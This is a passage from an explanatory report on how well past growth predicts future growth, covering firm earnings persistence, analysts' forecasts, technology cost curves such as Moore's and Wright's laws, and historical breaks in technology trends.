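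The test also considers only how a firm's growth ranks against that of other firms. A company that grew by exactly 9% every year for a decade would have a perfectly persistent trend, but it would never beat a median of 10%. If every firm's growth doubled, the results would not change. "No persistence" here means that the same firms don't stay ahead, which is a narrower claim than "fast growth soon stops". This limits how directly the result applies to a single AI trend.

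### Newer data and the largest firms

*Predictable EPS growth and the performance of value investing* (Sloan and Wang, 2023) repeated the runs test on US firms from 1998 to 2020. It also used a measure of earnings that leaves out most one-off items. The table shows how often firms achieved five-year runs in the two periods.

| Five-year runs (chance: 3.1%) | 1951–1998 | 1998–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, all firms | 6.3% | 10.3% |
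| Operating income, all firms | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Earnings, all firms | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Earnings without one-off items, all firms | not measured | 3.8% |
| Sales, large firms | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Earnings, large firms | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Earnings, technology firms | 4.1% | 2.7% |

The old result for earnings still holds, and technology firms have lost their slight advantage. But when Sloan and Wang removed one-off items, 3.8% of firms had five-year runs, so those items caused some of the earlier randomness. Sales growth became considerably more persistent, especially among large firms.

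However, a good part of large firms' success comes from beating the median more often in any single year. They did so for sales 63.7% of the time, which alone would give 10.5% of them five-year runs. The actual figure was 18.9%, which suggests that the same large firms kept beating the median. For earnings without one-off items, 4.8% of large firms had five-year runs, compared with the 4.2% implied by their single-year rate. The evidence that large firms' growth persists is therefore much weaker for profits than for sales.

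Today's dominant technology companies show that rapid growth can continue at enormous scale. From 2016 to 2020, Alphabet's earnings per share grew by about 16% a year and Apple's by about 20%. Sloan and Wang show that Apple's total profit grew more slowly than Alphabet's, at 14%. Apple was so profitable that it needed to reinvest only about a third of its earnings, and it used spare cash to buy back around 4% of its shares each year, which raised its earnings per share. These companies don't show how often rapid growth continues, because people choose them as examples after seeing how well they did.

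The Ben Graham Centre for Value Investing repeated the test separately in *Persistence and Predictability of Growth* (2026), a presentation with data from the investment firm Verdad. In the US from 1997 to 2022, 5.9% of firms had five-year runs in revenue and 4.7% in pre-tax profit. In Europe and Japan the figures were 4.5% and 3.8%. The US profit figure for all firms is about 50% higher than chance, although the presentation describes firms that start in the top quarter as having "no persistence". Verdad sells a fund that buys cheap companies, so it benefits if investors doubt expensive, fast-growing ones. The US revenue figure is also far below Sloan and Wang's 10.3% for almost the same years, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on the choice of firms and definitions.

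### Predicting growth without extending it

Growth can be predictable even if it doesn't persist. Chan and colleagues' best model used nine facts about each firm and explained only about 3% of the variation in five-year earnings growth. Sloan and Wang's model explains about 25%. The older model explains about 6% when applied to newer data, and 9% when one-off items are also removed. Most of the remaining gain comes from better predictors, including the firm's current earnings relative to its share price and analysts' forecasts for particular years.

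Past sales growth adds almost nothing to the new model, and its estimated effect on five-year earnings growth is indistinguishable from zero. Low initial profitability is more informative. The tenth of firms with the fastest earnings growth over five years began with a typical return on shareholders' equity of 4.4% and ended with 15.9%, so many of them were recovering from a weak start. The slowest tenth began at 13.3% and ended at 3.0%. Part of this pattern arises automatically because Sloan and Wang sorted the firms by their later earnings growth, but it also fits Fama and French's finding that profitability returns towards normal.

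Share prices also help predict growth, apparently because investors know things about a firm's prospects that its past growth doesn't show. *It's Not Higgledy-Piggledy Growth!* (1992) found that firms with high prices relative to their earnings went on to grow faster on average. Chan and colleagues saw little sign of this outside the very fastest growers, but Sloan and Wang found it across the whole range.

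### Analysts' forecasts

Professional analysts know far more about a company than its growth record. To see how much this helps them predict growth, Chan and colleagues sorted firms into five groups by analysts' long-term growth forecasts from 1982 onwards, then compared the forecasts with growth over the next five years. The growth figures leave out reinvested dividends.

| Group | Typical forecast, per year | Typical actual growth, per year |
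|---|---|---|
| Lowest forecasts | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% |
| Middle | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% |
| Highest forecasts | 22.4% | 9.5% |

Analysts overestimated growth for every group, most of all for the firms they expected to grow fastest. They ranked the groups roughly correctly, but they expected the top group to outgrow the bottom one by 16.4 percentage points a year, and the actual difference was 7.5 points, or 46% of that. A forecaster applying Kahneman and Tversky's correction to these numbers would keep a little under half of each forecast's distance from the average, and would also lower the average.

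Predicting much of even that 7.5-point difference required no expertise. Firms that pay large dividends keep less money to grow with, and the two groups' dividend yields differed by 5.9 points. The top group's result probably also overstates its growth, because 38% of its firms disappeared between the first and fifth years, compared with 23% of the middle group.

Analysts have reasons to be optimistic that are unrelated to forecasting skill. Chan and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts encourage trading and help an analyst's employer win investment-banking work. They thought these ties to investment banking were closer in the US than elsewhere in mid-2001, when analysts forecast long-term growth of about 18% for US companies and 11% for foreign companies of similar size. In *The disparity between long-term and short-term forecasted earnings growth*, Da and Warachka (2011) point to weak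 accountability. A long-term forecast covers three to five years, while an analyst's career lasts four years on average, so analysts have little reason to keep the forecast up to date.

Analysts predict earnings growth more accurately when they forecast earnings for specific years. Sloan and Wang calculated growth rates from such forecasts of earnings per share. With forecasts for three years ahead, the top and bottom fifths of firms by forecast growth differed by 40.4 percentage points in forecast growth and 17.7 points in actual growth over five years. The actual gap was therefore 44% of the forecast gap, compared with 23% for the usual long-term forecasts in the same period.

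Accuracy also depends on which line of the accounts an analyst forecasts. In the Ben Graham Centre for Value Investing presentation, the median three-year forecast for revenue growth was 7.1% a year, and actual growth was 5.7%. For pre-tax profit, the forecast was 15.1% and actual growth was 5.0%. Profit is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can cause a large error in profit. If a firm expects revenue of 100 and costs of 90, a 2% shortfall in revenue with no change in costs cuts its profit by 20%.

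### Base rates for fast growth

A forecaster can use the same records to see how unusual a proposed growth rate would be. This table gives Chan and colleagues' averages for yearly earnings growth, including reinvested dividends, over different periods. "Large" firms are those in the top fifth by stock-market value.

| Position among surviving firms | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 10 years, large firms |
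|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −37.9% | −10.3% | −3.1% | −0.9% |
| Median | 13.3% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| 75th percentile | 35.8% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| 90th percentile | 90.2% | 30.4% | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| 98th percentile | 435.3% | 62.4% | 33.4% | 23.8% |

The range of firms' average annual growth rates narrows sharply over longer periods. If every firm kept its own growth rate, the range would be as wide over ten years as over one. If each year's growth were independent of the last, averaging over ten years would narrow the range by a factor of about 3.2 (√10). On a logarithmic scale, the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrinks about fivefold. Fast years have therefore tended to precede slow ones, although the ten-year figures exclude firms that disappeared, which could also narrow the range.

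Among large companies that survived a decade, between 2% and 10% grew by at least 20% a year over that decade. These rates change over time. For all firms in the ten years ending in 1998, the 90th percentile of annual growth was 24.4%, four points above its long-run average. The right comparison also depends on what else the forecaster knows. For example, a firm recovering from a terrible year should be compared with other recovering firms.

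Chan and colleagues used the table to test the share prices of 1999. If a stock costs 100 times its yearly earnings and that ratio falls to a more ordinary 20 over ten years, the price must rise by a factor of 2.59 (1.10 to the tenth power) for investors to earn 10% a year. Earnings must then rise five times as much, by a factor of 13, which requires growth of 29.2% a year. Only about 5% of surviving firms had grown that fast for ten years, and fewer than 1% of large ones. At the end of 1999, companies priced this high relative to their earnings made up about 12% of the value of the US stock market.

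## What technology cost and performance curves show

A technology's past rate of improvement is a much better guide to its later progress than a company's recent earnings growth, which is a poor guide to its later growth. Competition may explain part of the difference. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, rivals copy it and the firm's extra profit disappears, but the product stays cheap. Researchers have tested how well past costs predict future ones by hindcasting dozens of *performance curves*, which are records of a technology's cost or performance over time or over cumulative production.

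### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use *Moore's law* more broadly, for the rule that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. *Wright's law* comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. It holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. With $c$ for the cost of one unit, $t$ for time in years and $x$ for cumulative production,

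$$\text{Moore: } c = c_0\,e^{-\lambda t} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c = c_1\,x^{-w}.$$

The improvement rate $\lambda$ is the drift with its sign reversed, since a falling cost has a negative drift. The exponent $w$ determines how much the cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated $\lambda$ at 0.121 and $w$ at 0.38 for solar modules. The cost therefore fell by about 11% a year, or by 23% with each doubling.

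Under Moore's law, technology improves with time, regardless of how much anyone builds or spends. People usually interpret Wright's law as learning by doing, so a technology stops improving if nobody makes it. The two laws give the same forecast if cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. For solar modules, cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by the Wright's law exponent of 0.38 gives 0.121, the yearly improvement rate in Moore's law. If cumulative production grew half as fast, Moore's law would still predict an 11% yearly fall in cost, while Wright's law would predict 6%.

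### Six rules tested on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. One alternative used only the current year's production, on the theory that progress comes from economies of scale. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. They collected 37,745 hindcasting errors for the remaining five.

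Of the five rules, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For all five, the fitted errors imply that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The choice of rule mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

The results also show that steady exponential progress is not unique to computing. Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates's remark that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", but in their data, technologies as ordinary as beer production also improved roughly exponentially, at a far slower rate.

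The two laws performed alike because cumulative production grows so smoothly that it carries almost the same information as the date. It is a running total, so good and bad years barely affect its growth. In Lafond and colleagues' data, yearly growth in beer production had a volatility of 0.091, while growth in cumulative production had a volatility of only 0.016.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, and Wright's law again did only slightly better, even though they supplied it with the actual future production. A real forecaster who uses Wright's law must first forecast production. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) projects that the cost of sending a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. Its central scenario assumes that payload to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. Averages over 10 or 30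 years give different growth rates, and so different costs.

Wright's law is more useful for deciding policy. If production causes costs to fall, a government can speed up progress by paying for more production. But lower costs may also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues don't settle the question. They cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

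### Forecasting from the latest point

For a forecast tied to a date, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate. Farmer and Lafond modeled it as a random walk with drift to work out how large the errors of such a forecast should be for the 53 of 66 technologies that passed their test for improvement (at the 10% significance level).

Using a random walk instead of a fixed line affects where a forecast starts. Nagy and colleagues used fixed lines, and their forecast for solar electricity begins with a sharp one-year drop. Solar costs had risen for a few years, partly because materials became more expensive, so the last observed cost was well above the line. A random walk starts from the latest observation. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is

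$$\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat\mu\,\tau, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m},$$

where $y_t$ is the latest logarithm of cost and $\hat\mu$ is the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The readings in between cancel out, so the estimated drift depends only on the first and last readings. This makes the forecast sensitive to one bad number. If $m$ is 5 and the latest reading is 10% too high, the ten-year forecast will be 33% too high, because the error raises both the starting point and the slope.

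With $m = 5$, the 53 technologies gave Farmer and Lafond 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead.

### The error formula

If the model is right, a forecast can go wrong for two reasons. The estimated drift may differ from the true drift $\mu$, and new shocks $n_i$ will arrive each year:

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i.$$

If the true volatility is $K$, each year's shock adds $K^2$ to the variance of the forecast error, so $\tau$ years add $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift is an average of $m$ changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. The forecast multiplies any error in the drift by $\tau$, which adds another $K^2\tau^2/m$.

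The forecaster doesn't know $K$ either, and has to use an estimate $\hat K$ from the same few years. If those years happened to be calm, $\hat K$ will be too small and the forecast will look too certain. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with the last factor in their formula for the normalised squared error:

$$E\left[\frac{\text{error}^2}{\hat K^2}\right] = \left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\times\frac{m-1}{m-3}.$$

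Suppose a forecaster has data on five yearly changes, with an estimated volatility of 0.10, and forecasts ten years ahead. The bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30 and the factor is 4/2 = 2, so the normalised squared error is 60. Multiplying its square root, 7.75, by the volatility gives a typical error of 0.775 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.17 in cost. The table compares this with a record of 20 yearly changes.

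| Years ahead | Typical error from 5 yearly changes | Typical error from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.17 | factor of 1.11 |
| 5 | factor of 1.56 | factor of 1.30 |
| 10 | factor of 2.17 | factor of 1.51 |
| 20 | factor of 4.11 | factor of 1.95 |

In the ten-year example, uncertainty about the drift contributes 20 to the bracket and future shocks contribute 10. The two contributions are equal when the forecast covers as many years as there are yearly changes in the record. For longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty is about the drift.

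The range of plausible outcomes is wider than these typical errors. The errors follow a Student *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve when the record is short. If the natural log of the cost in the example had been falling by 0.10 a year, the central forecast after ten years would be 37% of today's cost, with a 95% interval from 8% to 168%, so five years of decline don't rule out a higher cost a decade later.

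Lafond and colleagues derived a similar formula for Wright's law. When production growth has been steady, the formula multiplies the drift term by the square of the ratio of future to past production growth. If production grows twice as fast as in the record, the drift term quadruples. In the example, the bracket would rise from 30 to 90, and the typical error would be 1.7 times as large on the logarithmic scale. Expanding a technology much faster than before makes its cost harder to predict, even if Wright's law is correct.

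### Shocks that carry over into the next year

The squared errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts. They therefore let part of each year's shock $v_t$ carry over into the next year:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

With their adopted value of $\theta = 0.63$, a shock that raises the cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year. If $A$ stands for the bracket $\tau + \tau^2/m$ in the error formula, the carry-over replaces it with

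$$\frac{\left(1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta\,\frac{m-1}{m}\right)A - 2\theta}{1+\theta^2}.$$

For long records and distant horizons, the corrected formula gives a squared error about 1.9 times as large as before, so errors are 38% larger. With 20 yearly changes and a volatility of 0.10, the typical ten-year error rises from a factor of 1.51 to 1.73. The corrected formula is only approximate for short records, so for their tests with $m = 5$, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

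Predicted errors matched actual errors well. Both grew in parallel from 3 to 20 years ahead, although actual errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than predicted. The whole distribution of errors was also consistent with the model, while the version without carry-over clearly failed this test. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some bias, with costs falling slightly more slowly than predicted.

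Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the real ones, so this success is less impressive than it looks. When they estimated $\theta$ directly from the cost records, they got about 0.25. Yearly averaging could explain that value, since averaging a pure random walk over each year produces a $\theta$ of about 0.27. Something else must explain the rest of the excess error, and trend breaks are an obvious candidate. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they include carry-over partly to make the predicted errors as large as the actual ones. They also found that the best value changed with the length of the record and the horizon, which suggests that the model is missing something. A forecaster can still use 0.63 as a safety margin based on past errors without believing that shocks carry over that much.

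Another test by Farmer and Lafond gives better evidence that trends last. They varied the number of yearly changes behind each forecast from 4 to 16 and found that errors shrank with more data, roughly as they would if each technology's drift were constant. If drift had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts less accurate, and the longest records would not have produced the best ones. The test included only technologies with long records, so the result applies best to technologies that people had tracked for decades.

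### Faster progress is less steady

Technologies that improve faster also have larger surprises. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

$$K = 0.02 + 0.76\,\lambda,$$

which explains 87% of the variation in volatility. The table shows how well it fits some of them.

| Technology | Improvement rate | Actual volatility | Volatility from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
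| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Wind turbines | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Milk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

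For a technology with an improvement rate of 0.10, the line gives a volatility of 0.096. Its cost would rise about one year in seven, even if the underlying trend never changed. A single year of rising cost is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped.

The relation is less certain for fast technologies than the 87% suggests. Only the first five technologies in the table improve faster than 0.12 a year, so they largely determine the slope. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the logarithms of both quantities. For an improvement rate of 0.50, the curve gives a volatility of 0.31 and the straight line gives 0.40. The actual volatility for transistors was 0.24. With so few fast cases, the line can help a forecaster check whether an assumed volatility is plausible, but it can't replace data on the specific technology.

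### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. They started from the 2013 price and used 33 yearly changes, with an improvement rate of 0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and a $\theta$ of 0.63. These values give the following forecasts in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Central forecast per watt | 95% interval |
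|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.16 to $1.27 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

They estimated about a 5% chance that solar prices would be at least as high in 2030 as in 2013. The forecast interval is wide partly because prices had strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s.

Later evidence suggests that the central forecast was too high. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts made in earlier years with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies, including solar modules (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*). The models were based on Moore's law and Wright's law. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the central forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies.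 A forecaster who simply extended the past trend would have expected too little progress in those five. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections have remained too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

Another extrapolation in the same paper erred in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. They gave no error bars for this calculation and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. At the end of 2026, solar's share is still far below 20%. For solar, at least, extending the cost trend has been much safer than extending the deployment trend.

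Deployment has a ceiling, so an S-curve suits it better. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically correct to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead for a technology at only 5% of its eventual spread. But the sample excludes technologies that reached 5% of their expected market and then failed, and a forecaster at that stage can't tell whether a technology will mature or fail. Even with this method, the 90% interval for solar generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range.

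### Trend models and expert judgement

Meng and colleagues also compared the models' forecasts with those of experts. The models' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts generally gave narrower ranges, which suggests they were overconfident.

Expert forecasts of technology costs have been wrong in both directions. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power became cheaper much faster than experts had predicted in 2015. Trend models avoid some of the causes of these errors, such as vested interests and experts following one another. But they can't account for news that hasn't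 yet affected the data, and they can't forecast a technology too new to have a record.

The comparison covers only six energy technologies over at most ten years. Meng and colleagues think progress beat the forecasts because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. The five forecasts that were too high may therefore reflect one sector-wide change rather than five independent errors. They don't show that trend forecasts are usually too pessimistic, since forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's broader sample were slightly too optimistic at long horizons. An error formula that treats technologies as independent will understate how often many forecasts fail together.

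### How far the sample can be trusted

Most of the evidence on performance curves comes from a single database, whose compilers gathered whatever records they could find, largely in published research. Researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a technology that improved, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased for this reason.

Farmer and Lafond made this bias worse by removing 13 technologies, including crude oil, motor gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. If a technology's cost falls for ten years and then climbs back to where it began, it shows no improvement over the full record, so they would drop it. The test then leaves out the badly wrong forecasts that extending the early trend would have produced. A fairer test would keep all 66 technologies and, at each starting date, forecast the cost of every one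 that had improved over the previous five years.

Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held when they removed half of the technologies at random. This shows that the results don't depend on a small group of technologies, but random removal can't reveal a bias that affects the whole sample.

The 53 technologies are also not very varied. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. The data for many of these chemicals come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of making plastics and other oil-based products. A few more years of data might have added several trend breaks.

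Most of the records are short, often 15 or 20 years. Longer records count for more because they allow hindcasts from more starting years and over longer horizons. The 79-year record for US milk supplies about 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, while the 8-year record for sorbitol, a sweetener, supplies 3. Farmer and Lafond found broadly the same results when they weighted every technology equally.

Nearly all the records measure cost or price, which may not capture improvements in quality. A modern television does far more than an early one, so the fall in its price understates the progress. Farmer and Lafond argue that better data would make technology more predictable than they found it to be. Reducing random measurement errors would plausibly have this effect, but filling gaps in coverage might also add more failures to the data.

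The three main studies agree partly because they overlap. J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all three, and Lafond and colleagues took most of their technologies from Farmer and Lafond's list. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. Lafond (2025), *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this research, but the work it reviews comes from Lafond's own institute, INET Oxford. The institute now plans to collect similar data on how quickly AI spreads and improves.

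## How often technology trends have broken, and why

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors include the effect of any trend breaks in their cost records. But a forecaster can't use an average error to learn what causes breaks or whether there are warning signs. Individual cases are more informative, so this table lists some well-known breaks outside AI, with approximate dates and lengths.

| Series | Length of trend before the break | What changed | Main cause | Did anyone foresee it? |
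|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | 35 years | Nearly stopped rising around 2004 | Heat | Engineers knew the cause, but the industry forecast missed it |
| Cost per transistor | 50 years | Fell more slowly from about 2012 (disputed) | Costlier manufacturing | Partly |
| Air speed record | 53 years | Rose faster from 1956 | Supersonic jets | Partly |
| Air speed record | 9 years | Slowed from 1965, stopped in 1976 | Weak demand | Unclear |
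| DNA sequencing cost | 6 years | Fell faster from 2008 | A new method | Yes, a grant programme aimed for it |
| DNA sequencing cost | 5 years | Fell more slowly from about 2012 | The new method matured | Unclear |
| US nuclear building cost | 15 years | Began rising in the late 1960s | Longer, more complex projects | No |
| New drugs per research dollar | 60 years of decline | Began recovering around 2010 | Disputed | No |

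### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. It rose for decades as engineers shrank transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed why smaller transistors need not make a chip hotter, a result now known as *Dennard scaling*. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the arithmetic. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by 1.4, about twice as many transistors (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96) fit in the same area. Each one can switch 1.4 times as fast but uses 36% as much energy per switch. The heat from each square millimetre therefore stays about the same (1.96 × 1.4 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0).

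This works only if the voltage keeps falling. At a fixed voltage, each generation cuts the energy per switch only to 71% of its previous level, so the heat nearly doubles. Voltages stopped falling because transistors leak some current even when switched off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1-volt cut in the turn-on threshold. Lowering the threshold from around 0.8 volts, where it once was, to 0.3 volts multiplies the leakage by 100,000. The insulating layer inside each transistor also leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

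Single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, until growth slowed sharply around 2004. Clock speeds levelled off near 3 GHz (3 billion steps a second). Slides by Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describe this as the first stall in 35 years.

A forecaster could have predicted the slowdown in clock speed without knowing anything about heat. Slides by the computer architect Doug Burger attribute about 17% a year of the growth to faster transistors and about 18% to pipelining, which divides the work into more and shorter steps. These compound to 38% a year. But pipelining could not continue for long. One clock step lasted as long as 60 to 90 basic circuit delays in the late 1980s, and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Separating the two sources would have let the forecaster predict that growth would roughly halve.

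Engineers knew about the heat. Dennard's 1974 paper mentioned the leakage problem, and an October 2003 article in ACM Queue warned that voltage reductions would have to slow or even stop. Yet the industry's 2006 roadmap projected 20 GHz chips by 2012, according to a 2013 report from Sandia, a US national laboratory. That was too high by a factor of six or seven. The roadmap had assumed that speeds would grow almost 18% a year, which later editions cut to 8% and then to 4.3%. Its figures were partly targets for manufacturers, not just forecasts. They also described the transistors themselves quite well, but chip designers could not run the transistors that fast without overheating the chip.

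Sandia's report shows transistor density still growing at a fairly constant rate after 2004, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. The added processors help only when software can divide its work among them. Some industry estimates show cost per transistor roughly flat since about 2012, while Intel maintained that its own costs were still falling. Whether "Moore's law" broke in 2004 therefore depends on which of these measures a forecaster was extrapolating.

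### Air speed

The trend in the air speed record broke upward and then downward within a decade. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, examined the record in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. It rose by an average of 16 mph a year from 1903 until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British supersonic jet, beat the previous record by about 300 mph, or 19 years of progress at the old pace. The record then rose by 129 mph a year until 1965. Over the next 11 years it rose from 2,070 to 2,193 mph, only 11 mph a year, and it has not changed since 1976.

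Frank Whittle, who later developed the jet engine, predicted part of this in a 1928 thesis at a Royal Air Force college. According to HistoryNet, Whittle expected aircraft to fly much faster by flying higher, where the air is thinner. But piston engines and propellers lose efficiency with height, so speed would be limited without a completely new kind of engine. At the speeds of the time, jets looked like a poor replacement. An early calculation showed that at 250 mph a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine for the same useful power.

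### DNA sequencing

The cost of sequencing a human genome had been falling steadily since at least 2001. In January 2008 it suddenly began to fall much faster than the pace of Moore's law, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The sequencing centres it funds had just replaced the older Sanger method with machines that read many DNA fragments in parallel. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reports a fall from about $3 million in January 2008 to about $750,000 later that year.

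By the mid-2010s the cost had fallen from $3 million to around $1,000 in about seven years, halving every seven months on average. The next halving, to about $500 in 2022, took roughly seven years. Most of the fast progress came before 2012, so anyone who extended the new trend from then would have been badly wrong.

Past sequencing costs gave no hint of the 2008 break, but research funding did. In 2004, when sequencing a genome cost about $10 million, NHGRI began awarding grants for new sequencing methods. It aimed to cut the cost to $100,000 within five years and later to $1,000. A funding target is weaker evidence than a forecast, but the grants showed that serious work on replacing the existing methods was under way.

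Some of the sharpness of the break comes from how NHGRI measures cost. Its figures switched from the old method to the new one between October 2007 and January 2008, and they leave out the cost of developing the technology. From 2008, they also assume that a reference genome is available, which makes assembly easier. The break in cost per genome would have been sharper still, but the new machines read shorter fragments and have to cover each genome about 30 times instead of 6. The cost of reading a single DNA letter therefore fell about five times further than the cost of a genome.

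### Nuclear power and drug discovery

The cost trend for US nuclear power reversed. Building costs fell during the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then rose several-fold for plants begun later. Safety rules changed during construction, projects took longer and incurred more interest, and builders seldom repeated a design. South Korea built standard designs repeatedly and avoided most of this increase, so the cause had more to do with how a country built reactors than with reactor physics. Hardly any forecasters allowed for the increase in time, and US cost forecasts stayed far too low for decades as a result.

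From 1950, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline continued even as chemists learned to test compounds far faster and DNA sequencing became far cheaper. One explanation is that a new drug has to improve on all the good ones already available. Later counts suggest that the decline had stopped by about 2010.

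### AI Impacts' survey of sudden jumps

These cases are famous partly because they broke, so they can't show how often breaks happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a larger collection, covering 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. AI Impacts looked for *discontinuities*, sudden jumps above the previous trend, and measured each in years of progress. In its example, a quantity that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate that would have taken 100 years, so the jump is a 95-year discontinuity.

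| Result | Trends, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least one jump of 10 years or more | 20 |
| At least one jump of 100 years or more | 15 |
| At least one jump of 100 years or more that was clearly outside the past trend | 12 |

Ten events caused the jumps behind the last row, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons.

A jump in level differs from a trend break, but the two often occur together. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace describes the link between jumps and growth-rate changes as a quick observation that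 needs checking.

The survey probably overstates how common jumps are, because its researchers started from about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They call the results a loose upper bound for similar trends. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately checked 50 technologies and found a big discontinuity in 12 of them, or 24%. Sempere guesses that about a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8% of the 50.

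Some researchers doubt that the evidence shows real jumps. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) argues that nobody has demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. If a technology improves quickly and some of its records are missing, steady progress can look like a leap. AI Impacts tried to handle this by separating clear jumps from doubtful ones, but the sorting relied on its researchers' judgement.

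The results also depend on which curve a forecaster expects. In 1858 the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in warship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for warships' accelerating growth.

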